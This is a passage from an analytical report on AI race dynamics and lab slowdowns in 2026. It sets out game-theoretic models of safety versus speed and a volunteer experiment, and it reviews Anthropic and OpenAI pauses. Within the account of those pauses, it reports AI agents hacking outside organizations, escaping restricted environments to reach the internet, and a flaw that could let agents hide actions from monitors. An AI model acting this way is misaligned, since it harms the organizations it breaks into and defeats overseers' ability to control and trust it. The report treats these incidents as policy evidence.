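Forethought argues that if the United States moves faster now, it could go more slowly later, because a country far ahead has less reason to race. Its research note applies this argument to a merger of the Western AGI projects. Pooling their computing power could widen the American lead over China, but a merged project might be slower and less inventive, and it could provoke China to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought does not claim to know whether a merger would widen or narrow the lead.

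That argument assumes the leader will use its lead for safety at the right moment, but a leader can also use it to get further ahead. Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies' safety records, accused Anthropic of this in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he listed nine things the company had done in the past year, including signing a computing deal worth 500 billion dollars, setting up a secret chip-design team and handing 26 percent of its research work to its own model, Claude. He concluded that Anthropic simply wanted to reach superintelligence before anyone else. Amodei replied with nine decisions that had hurt the company's finances or competitive position. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included delaying the release of its Mythos model by four months and refusing to serve companies under Chinese control.

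Another of Amodei's reasons for staying near the front is what he calls a race to the top. When a responsible company shows that a safety practice is workable, competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this happens but points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes. Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also draws other companies into the same pursuit. If thezvi is right, the race to the top gives a careful company a reason to stay close to the front but not to extend its lead.

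### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a simple model of this choice in 2016, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate it with its formulas. Several teams compete to build transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change most important parts of life irreversibly. Four quantities describe the race:

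- Capability, *c*, is how quickly a team could build the AI if it took no precautions. It lies between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Safety, *s*, is the chance that the team's AI causes no disaster if that team wins. It lies between 0 and 1, and each team chooses its own.
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's safety affects the risk.
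- Enmity, *e*, is how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be, compared with a disaster. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it would as soon have the disaster.

A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Winning without one is worth 1, so the winner's expected payoff equals its own safety, *s*. A loser's expected payoff is (1 − *e*) times the winner's safety.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.5, enmity is 0.8, and both teams know all of this. If A chooses a safety of 0.40, its score is 0.7 − 0.40, or 0.30. B can beat that score with a safety just under 0.20, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.20. Letting A win would give B only 0.2 × 0.40, or 0.08, so B cuts its safety and wins. To prevent this, A has to lower its own safety to 0.25, where B no longer gains by overtaking it. B would have to drop to 0.05 to win, and letting A win is also worth 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05.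 A therefore wins with a safety of 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster.

In general, the winner's safety is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity in the example were 0.4, the chance of disaster would be 50 percent. If it were 0.2 or lower, A could be completely safe without falling behind.

If a slowdown reduces A's capability by 0.1, A's safety falls to 0.125 and the risk rises to 87.5 percent. If the reduction is 0.2, the teams are level, both cut their safety to zero, and disaster is certain. If it is 0.4, B leads by 0.2 and the risk returns to 75 percent, as when A led by 0.2, because the teams differ only in capability. In the rule for small changes, *w* is large here and *v* is zero, since a later arrival does not improve safety in this model. People who think extra time is valuable will want to add a term for it before drawing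 conclusions about slowdowns.

The model also assumes that a leader spends its whole lead on safety. A has no other use for the lead, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning by a narrow one. A real company can instead use the time to release another product, raise more money or start its next AI model. For such a company, the formula is closer to an upper limit on safety than to a forecast of it.

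More teams make the race more dangerous, because the average gap between the best two gets smaller. What the teams know matters too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman solved the model for teams that know no capabilities at all, teams that each know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With *μ* and *e* both at 0.5, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and *μ*, the average chances of disaster are:

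| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 81% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

A slight cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning only slightly when teams know nothing about anyone's strength, but it can win the whole race when they know everyone's, so close rivals drive each other's safety down. This is why knowledge of one's position can raise the overall risk, as Bova and colleagues note. The middle column is the worst in this example, which suggests that teams who already know their own strength would do better to reveal it. But with a much higher *μ*, where cutting safety helps a team little compared with the differences between teams, the last column is worse than the middle one.

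Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, in which developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a team, because some of the winner's prize goes to purposes the team also values. If the winner in the two-team example had to give away half the prize, and the teams considered the donations only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity would fall from 0.8 to about 0.44. A's safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.45 with no change in its lead. The promise would take effect only if every competitor signed it, and a winner with superhuman AI might be strong enough to break it.

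### When nobody knows who will win

Luck plays no part in who wins once the teams in the model know each other's capabilities, but real laboratories are less certain of the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) added uncertainty to the analysis of international technology races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) include the Emery-Xu model among those in which uncertainty, information and competition can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

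Adding luck to the two-team case shows how much uncertainty can matter, although this version is much simpler than a full model of such a race. Luck can shift the difference between the two scores by up to 0.3 in either direction, with every value equally likely. A is still 0.2 ahead, and enmity is now 1. Without luck, A would choose a safety of 0.20 and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. With luck, A chooses about 0.37 and B about 0.23. A wins 61 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 69 percent. Both teams are more careful because cutting safety no longer guarantees a win. But if luck can shift the difference by at most 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 86 percent, because B gets a real chance of winning and pursues it with almost no safety.

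Uncertainty also makes a lead less valuable. Another 0.1 of advantage for A lowers the risk by 10 percentage points without luck, but by only about 2 with the larger amount of luck. A becomes more careful as it pulls ahead, but B has less chance of winning and cuts its safety by the same amount. B still wins some of the time. Slowing a careful leader therefore does less harm in an uncertain race than in one where everyone can see who will win.

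### An experiment with paired volunteers

Researchers can look for B's reaction in people. Fernández Domingos and Han paired up volunteers and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice added to the player's risk of a setback, which could happen only if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward.

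The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. Players whose risk could reach 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as players whose risk could reach 60 percent, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then explored the data for other patterns, and the best supported was that players imitated their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen it.

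The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and by about a fifth in another (*p* = 0.113). By the larger estimate, a player who chooses Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 43 percent of the time when one step ahead and 57 percent when one step behind. Exploratory results this close to the usual 0.05 threshold often fail to replicate.

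For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed. If the opponent had played Safe, each step of lead raised the odds of another Unsafe choice by about a fifth. Leaders therefore tended to repeat their last choice, whether it was Safe or Unsafe. Players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponent, and a lead of one step meant two more Unsafe choices than the opponent. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of a company that leads because it has better researchers or more chips.

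A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including careful developers. The players were also individuals playing for small sums, without boards, investors or regulators. Their behavior makes it more plausible that followers take more risks and that rivals copy each other's recklessness, but it doesn't show how large either effect would be among AI companies.

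### A lead as a condition for pausing

In February 2026, Anthropic made its lead an explicit condition for pausing development. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that promise, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

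This company policy follows the reasoning in the Armstrong model, where a developer with rivals close behind allows itself less safety. The top American companies are usually only weeks apart, so by most measures the condition for a pause would seldom hold. Under such a policy, a company promises the most caution when it is far ahead and the least in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

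Amodei made what sounds like a broader promise in November. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). This promise applies with or without a lead, but only if Amodei changes his mind. thezvi sees no explanation of why Anthropic would notice in time that it could no longer build AI safely, or why it would then stop.

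### The delayed release of Mythos

Anthropic's longest delay of the year was to a product release rather than to its research. It had trained a Mythos-class model by February 2026 but didn't give the public access until June, because its safeguards against criminal hacking were unfinished. In the meantime, it let a few partners use the model to strengthen their defenses. According to 凤凰网, Amodei said the four months had helped companies prepare before AI with strong hacking abilities became widely available.

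The delay affected public rankings. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) reports that Mythos solved 77.8 percent of a hard software-engineering test, compared with 57.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But on the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's best public model in April scored 53, while GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 57. Meta's Muse Spark, released one day after Anthropic published the Mythos results, came within a point of Anthropic's public model. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI was still narrowly ahead in June.

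Amodei wrote that by delaying release, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." In his November essay, he wrote that the company had at various times sacrificed revenue or parts of its "commercial lead", which seems the better description. Customers could buy a rival's model during those months, but the delay did not by itself slow Anthropic's research. It also gave followers less to copy, so Anthropic's lead in capability could have grown.

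Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay. R&D World argues that a shortage of computing power also played a part. OpenAI shut down its video product Sora in March to free chips for other work, and in April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run Claude through some outside tools that used a lot of capacity. A company short of computing power might limit a large, expensive model to a few partners even if the model were harmless. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the four months each cause accounts for.

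### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI slowed its research in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Early tests of its next model, Astra, had also suggested a level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that right after the break-in, the company shut off its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then gradually restored this work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement on 18 August. OpenAI restarted that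 run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI used the pause mostly for security. It isolated risky work from the internet, began testing the barriers with simulated attacks, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, so some of the slowdown continues after the pause. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to protecting its systems.

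Anthropic slowed down in the same weeks. In July it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organizations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but the companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. He wanted the leading companies to slow down in ways that outsiders could predict and verify.

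By 7 September both companies had released new models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were level at the top of Artificial Analysis's index. The ranking shows that neither company's restraint let the other get clearly ahead. It doesn't show how much time the August pauses took, because the companies' relative positions would be the same whether each lost a few weeks or almost nothing.

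OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, halting training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

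Repairs made during such a pause may be incomplete, and outsiders have only partly checked them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more vulnerabilities at OpenAI. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

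Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day of OpenAI's September pause. By the end of the month, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 58, five points above what Astra and Fable 5.1 had scored at the start of September. This put Anthropic in the lead, but it had almost certainly finished training Opus 5.5 before the pause began, so it would probably have taken the lead anyway. Any effect of the 11 lost days of training would appear in OpenAI's later models.

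On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI set no public date for the release. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 six weeks after the halt, so OpenAI gave its closest rival an opportunity in the market. As with the Mythos delay, stopping the release did not by itself stop research on the next model.

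### Anthropic's November postponement

The most recent delay is Anthropic's postponement of pretraining to January, which did not follow any incident. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company says it is using the time. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The company also says it has built restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. If these figures are right, Anthropic is putting staff as well as time into safety, and the people moved to security work are not making the next model more capable.

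Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and nobody will be able to confirm when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. The delay wasn't new in November, because the company had told investors on 26 October, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. The same filing warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress compared with its competitors, so it at least expected restraint to put it at a disadvantage.

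That cost is hard to measure from stock prices. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay became news, but index funds also had to buy them that day. The rise is consistent with any of a protected lead in capability, a better reputation with regulators, or a delay that investors already knew about.

### How long the pauses were

Even a pause of many weeks can use up only a small share of a leader's lead if its rivals are far behind. The next table compares delays of known length with the roughly seven weeks that a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index, and with China's lag of about six months.

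| Delay | Length | Share of seven weeks | Share of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of Mythos | about 4 months | 245% | 66% |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August | 14 days | 29% | 8% |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, September | 11 days | 22% | 6% |
| Anthropic's pretraining, from November | at least 6 weeks | 86% | 23% |

For the three training delays, these shares are upper limits on the lead a company gave up. Each delay stopped only part of the company's research, and staff could still prepare experiments, improve data or work on algorithms. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all of its progress, OpenAI would have lost about half the time a top model usually stays on top. It would have lost less time relative to Anthropic, which was also slowing down in August.

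The Mythos delay is the only one that lasted longer than a leader typically stays on top, and its main cost was lost sales. OpenAI's pauses in training were all short, and each followed a specific failure or warning, so they were more like repairs than a choice to give up some of its lead for safety. Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best example of that choice so far. By Mathur's account, Amodei thinks that the leading American companies are often a few months apart and that China is generally six to 12 months behind. On those estimates, a six-week delay uses up a substantial part of the lead over an American rival but a small part of the lead over China. Epoch's figures imply a much smaller lead over American rivals.

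Amodei's proposals suggest how long he thinks a company can delay on its own. Anthropic says that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that would make future models more capable, although safety work can continue. He wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic has accepted alone.

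## How rivals respond when one lab slows

When one laboratory slows down, its rivals can keep their speed, slow down too, or speed up to take the lead. Their choice determines how much time the slowdown gains. So far, this report has attributed *f*, the share of a leader's delay that passes to the follower, to copying. Rivals can also change how much effort they put in, and among the leading American companies that may matter more than copying.

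OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed in August 2026, but each was dealing with break-ins by its own models, so neither was necessarily responding to the other. The pauses of 2026 therefore do not settle how rivals respond when one lab slows. Most of the work on this question is economic theory, and the theories conflict.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would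 permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh use the term "pacing" for moving with the threshold at speed *g*.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. In the simplest case, the hazard is the same however far the leading firm is above the threshold. There are then three possibilities:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its own plan while the other keeps to its plan), and permanent pacing is not.
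- If the hazard is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Some invented numbers show where these limits come from. Suppose a firm at full speed adds 50 percentage points to its own annual profit growth and subtracts 40 from its rival's, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. Each firm's profit then grows at 10 percent a year if both race and 5 percent if both pace. Racing together adds 5 percentage points to annual growth compared with pacing, so the firms race if the hazard is lower than that.

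If its rival never slows, a leader that drops to the threshold's speed avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, but its profit grows 25 percentage points a year more slowly. It will therefore slow down only if the hazard is above 25 percent a year. Between 5 and 25 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but racing is also stable because neither will slow down for a rival it expects to keep racing.

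Faster safety research lowers both limits. If the threshold rises at 80 percent of full speed, the limits fall to 2 and 10 percent a year, because racing then gains a firm less. Restraint would also be easier if the firms, which care only about their profits in the model, cared about anyone else a disaster would harm.

### Why the leader stops and waits

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down before the follower does. The follower races until it has caught up. The leader continues to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stops until either the threshold or the follower reaches it. If the threshold reaches it first, the leader moves with the threshold until the follower catches up. Both firms then pace. In terms of *f*, the follower matches none of the leader's slowdown until the lead is gone, and all of it afterwards.

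The leader has to wait for its rival to catch up, because a rival that is behind has no reason to slow down. Only the more advanced firm's position affects the hazard, so a follower that slowed would lose profit without making anyone safer. A leader that stops reduces the danger to itself, and once the two are level, its rival is willing to pace itself too. This works only if capabilities are not too far above the threshold. Otherwise, waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth, so the leader prefers to keep racing and keep its lead.

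Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with a hazard in the middle range, where the leader is slightly ahead and exactly on the threshold. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's future profits are worth 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate. Racing from the start would be worth 0.3448. By the same formulas, slowing down would be worth about 0.370 if the rival then slowed down too. Slowing therefore lowers the value of the leader's profits by 1.5 percent if the rival does not join in and raises it by about 7 percent if it does, so slowing is the better choice if the leader thinks the chance of the rival joining in is greater than about one in six. That cutoff would change with other numbers, but in this middle range the leader's best move depends on what it believes about its rival, which is one way a public promise could matter.

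### Hidden capabilities

In the first version of the model, the two firms can always see each other's progress, which AI companies cannot do. In a second version, a new capability becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races gains a lead during the lag and keeps it after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

Pacing can withstand more secrecy when the hazard is higher. In the invented example, with future profits discounted at 15 percent a year, a hazard of 6 percent a year makes pacing unstable if firms can hide their progress for more than about six months. At 10 percent a year the limit is more than two years, and above 25 percent a year pacing is stable however long firms can hide their progress. Secrecy is most destabilizing when the hazard is only just large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

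This version assumes that a hidden model carries no risk, which is hard to accept because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. If unreleased models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret also endangers itself, which should make cheating somewhat less attractive.

When a company withholds a product, followers have less to copy. But if it also hides what the model can do, rivals have less reason to trust that it is showing restraint. The company could avoid this loss of trust by publishing test results without releasing the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or by letting outside evaluators watch its internal research. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example.

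### Three labs and a prize

Gan reaches a less hopeful result with a model of three competing laboratories. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps to that share throughout the takeoff. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future value of all three. If they survive, one of them wins a prize for commercial leadership, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against that rival by 2.5.

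The value of a month is how much one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard. Under a common rule, all three laboratories arrive later together, so their chances of winning the prize don't change. Delay then costs them only the discounting of postponed profits, 0.25 percent a month, and is worthwhile as long as the value of a month is higher than that. A laboratory that decides alone counts only its own third of the losses from the danger its speed adds, which triples the requirement to 0.75 percent. It also loses some of its chance of winning to the others if it slows down alone, which adds another 7.5 points. A racing laboratory therefore accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by about 8.3 percent, 33 times as much as under a common rule.

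In Gan's model, three racing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that is best for the three together lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent. A milder rule, which can delay completion by at most 12 months, leaves it at 47 percent. Gan takes the two racing figures as assumptions from an example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on research. The model therefore estimates how much real laboratories would give up by racing this hard, but cannot show that they are doing so.

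Gan then considers what happens if one lab slows down and the other two respond however suits them. The completion dates in the next table come from his formula for research speed.

| Restrained lab's research share | It finishes in month | Rivals' research share | They finish in month | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 18 | 50% | 18 | 75% | 75% |
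| 10% | 28.2 | 46% | 18.5 | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 33.1 | 44% | 18.7 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 69 | 35% | 20.1 | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, one laboratory gives up almost all of its research and finishes 51 months later than it would have, while its rivals finish two months later. The rivals' delay is about 4 percent of the laboratory's, and the share is similar in the other rows. The model has no copying between laboratories, so their delay comes only from the rivals' own choices.

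Risk still falls by 18 points, from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of that fall comes from the restrained laboratory becoming far safer. Each laboratory contributes a third of the danger, so risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had stayed at 50 percent research. This result assumes that any laboratory can cause a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes only from the most advanced firm, so a laboratory does not reduce it by falling behind a racing rival.

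When one of three laboratories slows down, its rivals respond only slightly because two effects nearly cancel. The contest between the remaining two becomes closer, so an extra month of speed changes the odds more, which gives each a reason to hurry. But each also has a better chance of winning the prize, and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. For a small slowdown, the two effects balance exactly when the prize is worth three times each laboratory's other future value, as Gan assumes. With a smaller prize, the rivals would speed up. With only two laboratories, the remaining rival always slows down slightly.

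### Full publication

In Gan's model, if every laboratory published all of its capability findings immediately, all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Because they would share a single frontier, a laboratory that sped up would move its rivals forward as much as itself and could not improve its chance of the prize. It would also raise the danger of the whole frontier, so it would face the full ratio of danger to time saved, as under the common rule.

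Publication still helps followers catch up, but a leader that cannot stay ahead has no lasting advantage to race for. It also has no lead left to give it time for safety work.

In practice, a laboratory that publishes its findings after a few months keeps a head start of that length, so part of the contest remains. It could also keep some research private. Foreign laboratories would read the findings too, which the model leaves out. American companies that published everything might stop racing one another but give Chinese companies most of what they now have to steal or copy from the outputs of American models. Publishing how much computing power goes to safety, or how capable an AI model is, avoids that problem but does not remove the prize for winning the race.

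### When a promise slows rivals

A third model gives one laboratory's restraint more influence. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. According to an account from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the researchers work, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, and everyone can end up better off.

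A likely reason is that when a rival becomes less of a threat, a firm gains less from extra speed and can shift resources to safety. Similarly, in the Armstrong model, a team with a bigger lead chooses more safety. Gan's laboratories cannot do this because their safety share is fixed at 5 percent and computing power taken from research goes to customers.

A firm's commitment to slow down must be credible, because competitors have no reason to relax if the firm could quietly speed up again. Company commitments can change, as Anthropic showed in February when it withdrew its earlier promise to pause. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat commitment devices as something for policy to provide. They also find that when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources brings AGI sooner but lowers the risk, because the firms spend part of those resources on safety. Above a critical number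 of firms, more resources raise the risk.

Above that number, firms also race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that leaves the race would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Rivals may also respond in kind when a lab speeds up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so the gains from racing are smaller than they look to someone who takes the opponent's speed as given. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms sometimes delay so that they can learn from a rival's experience with a risky system, and that a rush to deploy becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. One possible reason is that when all systems share the same flaws, a firm gains little protection from holding back its own.

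### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) applies the reasoning about shared disaster to an extreme case. Two players, which Tan treats as countries, decide whether to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy takes almost everything if the AGI is safe, but both are ruined if it isn't.

Suppose the first player to deploy AGI gains 5 if it is safe and loses 1 from deploying it. Each player loses 20 if the AGI causes ruin, and the chance that it is safe is 80 percent. The first player can expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1, or −1. The second can expect −0.2 × 20, or −4. Both expect to lose, but going first is better by 3. If each player lost 40 from ruin instead, the figures would be −5 and −8. Going first would still be better by 3, because the expected loss from ruin is the same whether a player goes first or second.

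Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prize values at which players deploy despite an expected loss. In the example, a player deploys once the prize is worth more than 1.25 but needs a prize of 6.25 to break even. If the loss from ruin rises to 40, the player still deploys above 1.25 but needs 11.25 to break even. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region without deterring anyone from deploying.

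The incentive to race is stronger still if each player trusts itself more than its rival. If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, coming second is worth −6 when ruin is worth −20. When ruin is worth −40, coming second is worth −12, and the advantage of going first grows from 5 to 7. The players who most fear a catastrophe and doubt their competitors therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

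The figure of −4 for coming second assumes that the rival deploys now, with the same 20 percent risk. If waiting meant that neither player deployed, waiting would be worth 0, which is better than going first. Tan accepts that the situation is different before a race begins, and cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides hold back if the loss from misalignment exceeds the gain from going first. But he assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate regardless, so his analysis can't show whether a lab's slowdown would slow its rivals.

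Under the model's assumptions, the prize is the thing to change. If the loser of the race received about 44 percent of the winnings, players in the example would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together, counting the cost of ruin to each. Tan also considers making a player forfeit a large deposit if it deploys AGI without independent safety certification. This would have the same effect only if the deposit were twice the cost of ruin to one player, which he admits nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still narrow the suicide region.

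### Why the models disagree

The two models differ most in whether rivals can respond later. In Gan's model, each laboratory picks one research share for the whole takeoff period. If all three promised to keep the share that is best for them together, each would gain by breaking the promise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two firms watch each other and can answer a breach. In the middle range of hazards, they can sustain pacing if each firm paces for as long as the other does and races forever once the other stops. Real companies are somewhere in between, because they can change a training plan within weeks but see a rival's releases far better than its internal work.

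The models also differ in what a lab can achieve by slowing down. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model controls the danger, so it slows down when the hazard is higher. A player in Tan's model, like Fudenberg and Koh's follower, faces the same danger whether or not it deploys, so a higher hazard doesn't affect its choice. A company far ahead is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's leader, while companies only weeks apart are closer to Tan's players, because each can expect a rival to take the same risk soon afterwards.

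The value of second place matters in all of these models. When Gan lets the prize make up a quarter of the industry's future value instead of half, racing laboratories cut research from 50 to about 8 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. In Tan's model the loser gets almost nothing, and restraint disappears. The market so far looks more like a race with a valuable second place, since the lead has changed every few weeks and companies that lose it keep their customers and investors. AGI could make second place worthless, and if laboratories come to believe that the first to build it will win for good, they will become less likely to match a rival's restraint at the time when extra months matter most.

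Rivals would most likely keep their speed during a delay like Anthropic's six weeks. The delay is too short to change anyone's chance of winning by much, and rivals can't verify how much research it stops. Among these models, one company's restraint alone slows its rivals appreciably only in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and only if the rivals believe the restraint is real. So *f* for a small slowdown probably consists almost entirely of diffusion.

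### The coordination that laboratories proposed

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei tries to avoid this problem by asking everyone to hold back AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

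His competitors replied quickly. According to ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk as supporters. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools pacing would need.

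Altman's promise is a case of one company matching another's restraint, but the step it matched, having evaluators inside the company, does not slow the company down. Evaluators could help with pacing by shortening the time a company can race unseen, if they are free to tell its rivals or the public what they find. Neither company promised to slow down if the other did, which is the promise that would matter most in the models.

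The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, also leaves out speed. It commits the companies to internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but it has no penalties. In Gan's model, such an agreement can lower the risk by increasing safety work, but the laboratories offset part of that reduction by doing more research. If each had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, they would raise the share for research from 50 to 75 percent by leaving less for customers, and the risk would be 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

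### Whether a joint freeze protects the leaders

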